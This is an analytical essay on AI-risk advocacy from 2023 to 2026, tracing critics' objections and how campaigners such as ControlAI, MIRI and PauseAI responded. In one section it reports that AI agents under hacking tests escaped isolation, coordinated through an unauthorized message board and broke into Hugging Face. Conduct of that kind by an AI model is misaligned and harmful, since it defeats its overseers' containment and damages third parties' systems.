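The campaigns did more visible damage to relations with AI ethics researchers. In 2021 Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell published a paper on the dangers of large language models, which they called "stochastic parrots" because the models string likely words together without understanding them. The pause letter cited this paper to support its opening claim that AI could pose profound risks.

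On 31 March 2023, the four published a reply to the letter. They agreed with some of its proposals, such as labelling AI-generated media, but thought the letter's fearmongering and hype overshadowed them. They wrote that the harm came from what companies were already doing, including exploiting workers and taking other people's data. They wanted regulators to make companies be open about their systems and accountable for them.

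Others distrusted the signatories. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) cites Meredith Whittaker's complaint that some of the main signatories ran AI companies and could have paused development themselves. The researcher Joanna Bryson called the extinction statement "openly regulatory interference". *Measuring the Machine* calls both the letter and the statement "the Pause letters", although the statement did not ask for a pause. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the statement but not the letter, so Whittaker's complaint fits the statement better. The paper was still treating the two as one in 2026, which suggests that critics had hardly noticed the difference.

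The quarrel was older than the letters, but Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas wrote in *Views on AI aren’t binary — they’re plural* (2024, first posted in December 2023) that open letters, media attention and social media posts had made it more prominent. They described each side's caricature of the other to argue that both caricatures were false, and recorded the complaints behind them.

Ethics researchers complained that safety advocates took money and attention away from people suffering harm now, and came from too narrow a section of society to speak for humanity. Some had suffered professionally for criticizing AI companies, then watched the same companies take an interest in extinction risk. They had also seen safety advocates gloat about press coverage, though Ó hÉigeartaigh had advised against gloating. Safety advocates complained that critics answered them with insults, such as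 comparing their worries to a religion, and gave no good argument that uncontrollable AI was impossible. Some safety advocates compared working only on present harms to rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic.

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas thought the deepest disagreement was over how likely people were to lose control of AI. Most other differences, about urgency, money and whether the other side was sincere, followed from it. But the two groups often supported the same policies. Both wanted stronger regulation, distrusted the companies' assurances, and feared that mistakes built into AI now would be harder to undo later. The vocabulary made the disagreement worse. "Near-term" sounds dismissive to someone who studies discrimination that will last for decades, and a faulty AI system that leads police to arrest someone is also a safety problem.

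This shared ground should have made an alliance possible in 2023, so the quarrel did real harm. It is harder to say how much of that harm came from campaigning. The ethics researchers objected to the letters' claims about what was dangerous, and they would have objected to the same claims in a private briefing in Congress if they had learned of it. But publicity made the disagreement bitter by turning it into a contest for attention.

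### The cooler years

Ó hÉigeartaigh's forecast would have looked impressive if he had chosen 2025 instead of 2028. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, and President Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025. That February, France hosted a successor to the Bletchley Park summit and called it the AI Action Summit. Vice-President J. D. Vance told the delegates that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. The United States and Britain declined to sign the closing declaration.

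Many researchers doubted that existing methods would lead to human-level AI. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to achieve it.

Governments and newspapers lose interest in most subjects after a year or two, and the new American administration had its own reasons to favour speed, so the drop in attention does not show that people had stopped trusting the warnings. In Paris, Vance suggested that large companies asking for safety rules might want them for their own benefit. He could have made this accusation of regulatory capture even if nobody had issued an alarm too early.

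Polls also don't show whether the public felt misled. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) notes that 70% of American voters agreed with the wording of the extinction statement in July 2023, while about 40% of Harvard undergraduates did in a 2024 survey. Students at one university differ from voters in too many ways for the lower figure to show a decline in agreement.

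### Attention returns

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models. The evaluation group METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated through an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Leong (2026) wrote on the EA Forum, in *What should the EA community be doing now*, that the break-in had "blown the Overton Window right open". He warned that this opening might not last, since the one after ChatGPT had not.

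Attention grew in September, when a researcher left Anthropic over fears that AI would escape control. *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* (Thompson, 2026) described dozens of politicians around the world calling for new safety rules. Several heads of AI companies then called for a slowdown, according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*, and China dismissed the idea as a Cold War tactic. Paul Christiano had explained in 2023 why he was not campaigning for a pause. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that he now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

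Later that month, Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and 20 others published a paper warning that AI might soon improve itself faster than people could respond. Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, covered it for Axios, and the Korean reporter Jeong (2026), in *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대*, gave more detail. At Anthropic, the share of research tasks that AI completed with people only supervising had risen from 1% in March to 26% in August. The authors thought that within two years AI could carry out most complex AI research projects, including ones that take people months. They wanted governments to station inspectors inside AI companies and have the power to halt work that failed safety standards. One of the authors, Anthropic's Jack Clark, had become increasingly doubtful in 2024 about strong measures of this kind.

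The public was also worried. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an October poll in which 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and 8% thought it was developing too slowly. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. President Trump still opposed a slowdown because he feared it would help China.

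### How fast AI has advanced

The researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2023 expected AI to need about 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions with a million-dollar reward each. Three years later, in November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with the company's AI.

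METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. It reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold in a year. The length was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, the best public models reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. Most of METR's tasks involve software and have answers that are easy to check, so the measure is less informative about work that is hard to judge.

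Forecasters disagree about what comes next. The AI Futures Project, which Daniel Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* the same month. The update gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Several of its forecasters want AI slowed down, though that alone would not explain why their dates moved so sharply in one update. In a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel hosted on 27 November, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produced AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040.

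If Erdil's date of 2040 is right, Ó hÉigeartaigh's sense of timing was roughly right, because the warnings came 17 years before that. But Ó hÉigeartaigh also expected people to look back on 2023 as a little silly, and he could be wrong about that even if Erdil is correct. In late 2026 the public and many leaders were alarmed although no catastrophe had happened, as one would expect if his prediction were wrong. The readers who told him in 2023 that impressive progress would keep people worried have been more accurate so far. A reader who shared his worry expected people to enjoy well-behaved chatbots and forget the danger, which fits 2024 better than 2026.

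### What lost trust may have cost

The early warnings may have done harm even though attention later returned. Someone who dismissed them in 2024 may have changed their mind in 2026 only because of the break-in, after two years in which they could have been preparing. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, had become less interested in the subject by 2024. After the break-in, a commenter on Leong's post pointed to Lieu's work with Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, on an AI Kill Switch Act. Lieu's interest clearly recovered, but the bill might have come sooner if he had stayed interested.

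The same commenter had seen people on Reddit insist that anyone who believed the reports about Hugging Face was falling for AI companies' marketing. This is the closest match to the fable in the record, since something alarming had happened and some people refused to believe it. But they seem to have distrusted the companies more than the advocates, and a few Reddit threads cannot show how common the reaction was. Another commenter on Leong's post said the break-in was the first AI development their mother had heard of. If many people were like her, the warnings of 2023 had neither persuaded them nor made them less trusting.

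Fast progress makes the premise of the crying-wolf argument less plausible, but it also makes any lost time matter more. If the AI Futures Project is right that AI will surpass top experts by the end of 2027, the cool period from the start of 2024 to the spring of 2025 took up about a quarter of the time between the extinction statement and that point. If Erdil is right, those 15 months were less than a tenth of it. Advocates who expect fast progress therefore have the most reason to find out whether premature alarm caused the cooling. Nobody has shown that it did, and a new president and heavy industry lobbying could explain the cooling without it.

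## Which objections changed what campaigners did

Campaigners had reasons besides the 2023 criticism to change their methods, such as a vetoed bill or a new president, so a later change does not by itself show that critics influenced them. The best evidence of influence is a group's own explanation, or a change made very soon after the criticism. On that evidence, critics had some influence on the wording of proposed laws and very little on the decision to raise a public alarm.

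### Where campaigners gave way

The Center for AI Policy made the clearest concession in August 2023, when it narrowed its licensing plan because LessWrong readers had shown that the plan would cover thousands of harmless models.

Some campaigners also accepted weaker laws, but mainly because a stronger bill had failed. After California's governor vetoed SB 1047, the bill that succeeded it mostly required transparency from companies. Nate Soares recalls in *A case for courage when speaking of AI danger* that a friend who helped write SB 1047 thought a slightly weaker bill might have passed. The friend's view fits Trevor Levin's advice to start with small reforms, though the friend drew the lesson from the veto. PauseAI, however, kept calling for a halt.

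The anonymous lab researcher's complaint about protests against the most safety-minded companies can't have prompted the September 2023 protest at Meta, because the researcher praised that protest in the same post. Holly Elmore chose Meta because it was publishing its model weights. Activists later returned to the other companies. In 2025 Michaël Trazzi spent a week on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London offices, as Transformer reported, and in March 2026 a group called Stop the AI Race gathered outside Anthropic.

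Activists had also handed out a research paper to Meta employees before Levin praised them for it, so the handout is at most evidence that the organisers already shared his worry about overstated claims.

The fear of partisanship had more visible effects. Felix de Simone, an organiser at PauseAI US, told Transformer that the group needed bipartisan messages to keep AI from becoming a party issue in America, as climate change had. "We need to avoid this outcome at all costs," he said. He shared the critics' aim but credited his view to his experience working in environmental policy.

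Jason Green-Lowe had advised groups to hire people from both parties, and some groups founded later aimed to reach both. Humans First, a political advocacy group, has a Head of Left Coalition. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist, runs the Alliance for Secure AI. These appointments are weak evidence that anyone listened to the critics, since most lobbyists in Washington want contacts in both parties.

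### "Security" instead of "safety"

In February 2025, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, days after Vice-President Vance told the Paris summit that he had not come to discuss AI safety. Some advocates also changed their vocabulary.

Leicht thought that replacing "safety" with "security" would fool nobody. He imagined "Paul, head of AI security" going to Congress to warn about loss of control and ask for limits on open models. People would soon notice how much Paul resembled "Saul, head of AI safety", whom they knew from earlier years, and ask what the difference was. Paul would need a better answer than that Republicans like the word "security".

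One of Leicht's readers answered by distinguishing safety, which is about the harm we might do to others, from security, which is about the harm that might be done to us. The reader thought that governments in a harsher world would ignore safety but might cooperate on security if they came to see AI as a threat to the state itself. This would help Paul only if he changed his argument as well as his job title.

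Another reader recalled the 1950s American debate about banning nuclear tests. Scientists who opposed testing on moral grounds had to accept the nuclear deterrent before officials would listen. Other, equally qualified scientists then disputed whether a ban would work, which weakened the ban and the public's trust in scientists as neutral experts. Advocates who adopt the language of national security may face the same problem, because the government has its own national security experts.

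The timing suggests that advocates changed the word to suit new governments. The Future of Life Institute chose a different label, "Pro-Human", for a declaration and an assembly. It was already promoting both when Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed world leaders' calls at the United Nations for a slower pace but asked for practical solutions. The label can cover jobs and children as easily as extinction, so the institute may have chosen it mainly to find allies rather than in response to the objections of 2023.

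### Soares's case for courage

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky work, did the opposite of what many critics had advised. After focusing on technical research for most of its existence, it announced in January 2024 that it would prioritize policy and public communication because it no longer expected alignment research to succeed in time.

Soares argued for blunt warnings in mid-2025, shortly before he and Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He believed that listeners copy a speaker's attitude, so people who seem ashamed of their fears teach others to dismiss them. He described a dinner at which he urged the other guests to tell an elected official what they really thought. The boldest warning anyone gave was that AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that he was far more worried about AI improving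 itself and wiping out humanity, and that this could start within three years.

Soares also had an answer to the fear of regulatory capture. He had urged the drafters of SB 1047 to say openly that AI could cause extinction and to ask for rules strong enough to prevent it. When Vance later said that regulation would entrench large companies, Soares took this as a sign that politicians saw AI as an ordinary young industry. In his view a mild bill encouraged that impression, because people who truly believed that everyone might die would ask for more than annual reports.

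The friend who had worked on the bill drew the opposite conclusion from the same veto, and Soares admitted that the veto could not settle their disagreement. One reader asked which opponents of the bill would have supported a stricter version. Soares replied that he remembered expecting his version to be less likely to pass but better for public debate, though he added that hindsight might have influenced his memory.

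His best evidence was the response to the book. Of about seven national security professionals whom he and Yudkowsky approached, five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement, and one said they had no time. That surprised even the friend who had worked on SB 1047. But praising a book is much easier than casting a vote, and most elected officials declined to comment, including some who praised the book privately.

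The friend also pointed out that courage might not have worked in 2023 even though it worked in 2025. Another reader thought opinion in Washington had shifted almost entirely because AI had improved. If so, advocates who were cautious in 2023 and Soares in 2025 may each have been right at the time.

A month after the book appeared, the Future of Life Institute published a short statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support for it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed, as did Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser.

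This demand differed from the pause letter's. It named no model and set no limit on computing power, so it avoided the objection that such a limit would have to fall every year. The ban would start at once, as in an unconditional pause, but its supporters stated in advance what would end it. They did not say how a government would recognise superintelligence before someone had built it.

Max Tegmark, the institute's president, divided the safety community into people who wanted to race to superintelligence safely and people who did not want to race. *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a reply on LessWrong, called this framing counterproductive. Richard Ngo and Andrew Critch had asked campaigners in 2023 to keep good relations with AI developers, but Tegmark's framing pushed people at those companies to choose a side.

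### ControlAI's direct approach

Gabriel Alfour links the 2023 argument about honesty to a later test of it. He is the Gabe who wrote with Connor Leahy that hiding a wish to stop AI was a form of lying. According to the podcast Clearer Thinking, he founded Conjecture with Leahy and advises ControlAI.

Alfour (2026) recalled in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* that ControlAI first ran short campaigns on the Bletchley summit, the European Union's AI Act and deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings), partly to get its funding started. It then raised money for a long campaign on superintelligence and extinction. This campaign began with traditional methods, but their results were unclear. Many experts told the group that politicians could not bear to hear about extinction or binding rules, and some recommended focusing on current issues instead.

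ControlAI ignored this advice and adopted what it called the Direct Institutional Plan. Staff emailed politicians they did not know, met them in person and told them about the risk of extinction. Alfour described four steps:

1. Get someone's attention.
2. Tell them about the danger.
3. Persuade them to care.
4. Give them something to do about it.

He thought other groups had spent years worrying about the third step even though it was the easiest, since people already want to stay alive. Most of the politicians ControlAI met had never heard that AI might cause extinction. The obstacle was their ignorance, which advocates had left uncorrected by keeping quiet for fear of resistance.

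In a little over a year, ControlAI briefed more than 150 British lawmakers, and 112 supported its campaign. In January 2026 the House of Lords held two debates, one on the risk of extinction and one on a possible international moratorium on superintelligence. Alfour credited the campaign with both debates.

A reader of his post counted only 35 MPs among the 112 legislators, or about 5% of the House of Commons. The others sat in the Lords or in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Of the 35 MPs, 33 had recently signed another motion on AI, so such signatures may be easy to get. The reader looked up what five of the MPs had said about AI and found that only one had spoken about superintelligence. The director of a French group that does similar work was more impressed by the total.

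ControlAI's results contradict the experts who said that politicians could not listen to such warnings. They are weaker evidence that persuasion is easy, because lawmakers who accept a briefing from strangers are probably more open-minded than those who ignore the email. A signature also commits them to little. Another reader predicted that passing a law that cost companies a lot of money would require real persuasion. Alfour replied that he wanted a series of public political actions, each harder than the last. This resembles Levin's ratchet, except that ControlAI begins by talking about extinction.

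The harshest criticism of ControlAI's honesty concerned its deepfakes campaign, even though that campaign was the closest to what the experts had recommended. One reader called it misleading and suspected that the group had exaggerated a smaller problem to slow AI down. Alfour denied this, but he too now regarded such campaigns as a distraction.

### PauseAI and its reluctant sympathisers

PauseAI kept its name and its central demand. Elmore had considered "Pause God-like AI" in the jacobjacob dialogue, but thought extra words gave people more ways to misunderstand.

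PauseAI UK grew without becoming a mass movement. *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore*, a report by the Turkish news agency Anadolu, describes hundreds of people marching through London with the group in November 2026. That is about as many as the 300 who attended the largest protest mentioned in the group's earlier fundraising appeal.

Some people who shared the campaigners' fears still would not endorse their campaign. In the 2025 discussion of Soares's essay, one reader said that someone who put the risk at 25% could imagine many ways a movement could stop AI and make things much worse. The reader compared this to leftists in Iran who said the Shah's rule was ridiculous and should stop. They may have been right about the Shah, but what replaced him mattered too.

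Another reader noticed that many people in the community wished AI development would stop but told outsiders that stopping was naive, because they feared it would be done in a harmful way. In response to the campaigners' argument, one doubter who admitted to having done this promised to say more often that they wished nobody would build AI.

Other sympathisers objected to the groups they would have to work with. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, told Transformer that people with a poor understanding of AI would overwhelm any alliance with broader anti-AI groups. He gave the argument over data centres' water use as an example. Trazzi, by contrast, had found a PauseAI protest too small and too brief, and went on hunger strike because he thought it would be harder to ignore.

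By October 2026 the alliance Nguyen feared was forming. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) describes a walkout in 50 American cities and college campuses. Irreplaceable, a group founded by climate activists and union and civil rights leaders, organised it. About two dozen people came to OpenAI's San Francisco office, where one sign read "Water For People, Not Data Centers" and a speaker from Stop the AI Race addressed them.

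Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists 18 partners, most of them left-leaning, including Stop the AI Race, the Sunrise Movement and the Women's March. PauseAI is not on the list. Its absence fits de Simone's wish to avoid a party label, though PauseAI may have had other reasons for staying out.

### Leicht's attack on a pause

In the spring of 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to halt data centre construction. A week later Leicht argued in *Press Play To Continue* that even someone who cared only about catastrophic risk should oppose a pause.

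He thought AI was developing under unusually favourable conditions. Several competing private companies led the field. Democracies controlled most of the supply chain for advanced chips. New ideas needed nearly all the computing power available, so little overhang had built up. He feared that if a pause ruined the companies' investors, development would resume later under worse conditions, perhaps under an authoritarian government.

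His main argument was that safety advocates would have little say in writing a pause law. A pause appealed to the left and right wings of American politics, and he thought moderates distrusted ideas that came from both extremes. If an alliance of the two wings did win, safety advocates would be among its weakest members, because people worried about jobs, the environment or the power of large companies had more voters behind them. Those groups' politicians would want a victory before the presidential primaries, so they would pass a ban at home and leave the international treaty for later.

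Leicht considered this second-best pause the worst outcome, because he thought money and researchers would move abroad. The bill included limits on chip exports, but he expected supply chains to shift and existing chips to accumulate in other countries. Nora Belrose had made much the same prediction in 2023, when nobody in Congress was proposing a pause.

Leicht also denied that a radical demand would help moderates in this case. Democratic moderates were not offering a gentler version of the moratorium. Critics had called it "idiocy" and "China First" within hours of its introduction, and he expected other politicians to condemn it too, as an easy way for them to show that they did not oppose technology.

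His alternative was for governments to first require transparency and protect whistleblowers, then build a market of closely supervised independent auditors, and then use what the auditors learned to choose additional narrow rules.

A supporter of a pause replied on LessWrong, taking the essay section by section:

| Leicht's argument | The reply | Leicht's answer |
|---|---|---|
| A pause would give up today's favourable conditions | A pause buys time to improve them | He had explained this badly, but a market crash could push developers towards methods that are harder to watch |
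| Moderates will never support it | Politics is changing quickly, and passing a law matters less than solving the problem | None in this exchange |
| The United States would pause alone | National security officials would resist, and the president would veto the bill or seek a treaty | This needs officials strong enough to delay a pause but too weak to stop it |
| Safety advocates would lose control of the details | The movement is coming anyway, so they should help to steer it | They could discredit their own cause without gaining enough influence to steer |
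| Transparency and audits should come first | If auditors find that a system is too dangerous, what happens then? | None in this exchange |

The biggest gap in Leicht's plan is that it doesn't answer the last question. He left his final step unspecified because he thought nobody knew enough about future AI to choose one. The anonymous lab researcher had answered the question in 2023 with a conditional pause. But on steering, both sides relied on an unlikely chain of events. The supporter's plan required security officials to turn a national pause into an international one. Leicht's argument assumed that safety advocates would have enough influence to help pass a bad law but not enough to improve it.

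### The dispute after the summer of 2026

In early September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a second proposal, and they unveiled the bill on 23 September. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), it would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. It would also ban systems with warning signs such as the ability to deceive people or modify themselves.

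The populist bill had therefore kept the concern about losing control of AI, which Leicht had thought unlikely. But he could still point out that the pause would not wait for the international agreement the bill directed officials to seek. Casar acknowledged that people, including some in the technology industry, had objected to this.

The Alliance for Secure AI acted much like the moderates who Leicht said did not exist. Steinhauser said Sanders and Casar deserved credit for taking superintelligence seriously, but he asked for "a more measured approach" and did not endorse the ban.

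Company leaders had moved even further. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that on 12 September Dario Amodei called for slower development of the most advanced models. Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed him within nine hours. Amodei thought democracies could slow down only as much as their lead over China allowed. Berkowitz suggested that the companies might be trying to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others, and named Sanders's proposal as the more extreme alternative.

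This is what Elmore had hoped for in 2023, when she expected demands for a halt to make milder rules look reasonable. But OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face that July, and an Anthropic researcher had just left the company with a public warning. Either event could have prompted the companies to act without Sanders. David Sacks dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, their appeal was "just another bid for regulatory capture". He aimed the accusation at companies, as critics mostly had since 2023.

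The old objections were still common inside the safety community. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) wrote in November that the people around her thought it sophisticated to worry about over-regulation. She considered that risk tiny next to the risk of doing too little. She compared people who feared an endless pause to someone on fire who refuses to be put out for fear of never getting warm again. She also rejected the idea that the public was a wild god whom nobody should wake.

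wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, took the other side later that month. AI progress depended on a huge flow of investment, the essay argued, and a pause would frighten investors so badly that it might never restart. Matthew Barnett had worried in 2023 that officials would refuse to lift a pause. Here the worry was that nobody would pay to resume.

By December, people who agreed on slowing down were arguing about how to do it. Lifland estimated that Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because other research would continue. Anthropic would also try waiting 14 days before using a new model to help build the next one. Lifland expected this to do more, delaying AI that could fully automate AI research by about two weeks if the company kept it up. Amodei favoured blocking models that became more capable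 without becoming safer, while Lifland preferred a direct limit on the computing power used for AI research. Their disagreement continued a dispute over conditional and unconditional limits that had begun with earlier models.

### Threats and violence

Critics had warned that extremists would discredit everyone who feared AI. In November 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after an activist allegedly made a threat. Transformer reported that the activist was said to be a senior member of Stop AI, a group that used sit-ins to block OpenAI's entrance. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence. Stop AI had long said it would not work with anyone who planned violence, but it could not control what each member did.

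A more serious attack followed on 10 April 2026, when someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house before dawn. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters. According to Transformer, officers reportedly found a document in his bag with the names and home addresses of other AI executives. He had also reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over about two years. PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence".

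PauseAI forbids its members to break the law, but its name still appeared in the story because anyone can join a public chat server. The rule may have helped PauseAI answer accusations, since the group's condemnation matched a policy it already had.

The Center for AI Safety also had trouble with extreme language after it hired John Sherman, a video producer, to lead its public engagement. Clips surfaced in which he said the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to go to the labs and burn them down. The center parted with him a little over two weeks after hiring him and said such statements did not reflect its values. Sherman regretted his words and said he had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut AI down. The center's decision fits the critics' warning, but the center cited its values as the reason, so the case does not show that the warning prompted the decision.

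Neither incident visibly ruined the moderates. Five months after the attack on his house, Altman supported a slower pace of AI development, and members of Congress were asking for new laws. But the break-in at Hugging Face had changed the debate in the meantime, so nobody can tell how much support the moderates lost because of the violence. Comparing polls from just before and just after 10 April would be a better test.

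### Objections and responses

| Objection | Response | Evidence | Resulting tactic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing would cover harmless models | Heeded | The Center for AI Policy changed its plan after readers complained | Narrower tests and exemptions |
| Strong bills will fail | Partly heeded | An author of SB 1047 thought a weaker bill might have passed, but drew this from the veto | A transparency law in California, while PauseAI kept demanding a halt |
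| Protests should spare the most safety-minded companies | Overridden | Elmore had her own reason for choosing Meta, and activists later targeted Google DeepMind and Anthropic | Protests at any leading company |
| Activists overstate their claims | Probably coincidence | Activists handed out research before Levin praised them for it | Research papers at one protest |
| Campaigning will make safety a party issue | Heeded by some groups | De Simone cited the example of climate change; Stop the AI Race joined a left-leaning walkout | Bipartisan messages from PauseAI US, left-wing alliances elsewhere |
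| The word "safety" puts officials off | Heeded in name | The change followed new governments, and Leicht thought it fooled nobody | "Security" in new names |
| Talk of extinction costs credibility | Overridden | Soares and Alfour both explained why they rejected this advice | MIRI's book and ControlAI's briefings |
| Governments will enact a bad pause | Partly answered | The September 2026 bill told officials to seek a treaty, but its pause would not wait for one | A ban on superintelligence, with a pause until rules exist |
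| Extremists will discredit moderates | Possibly heeded | PauseAI and Stop AI condemned violence, and the Center for AI Safety parted with Sherman, but the center cited its values | Quick condemnations and, at PauseAI, a ban on breaking the law |
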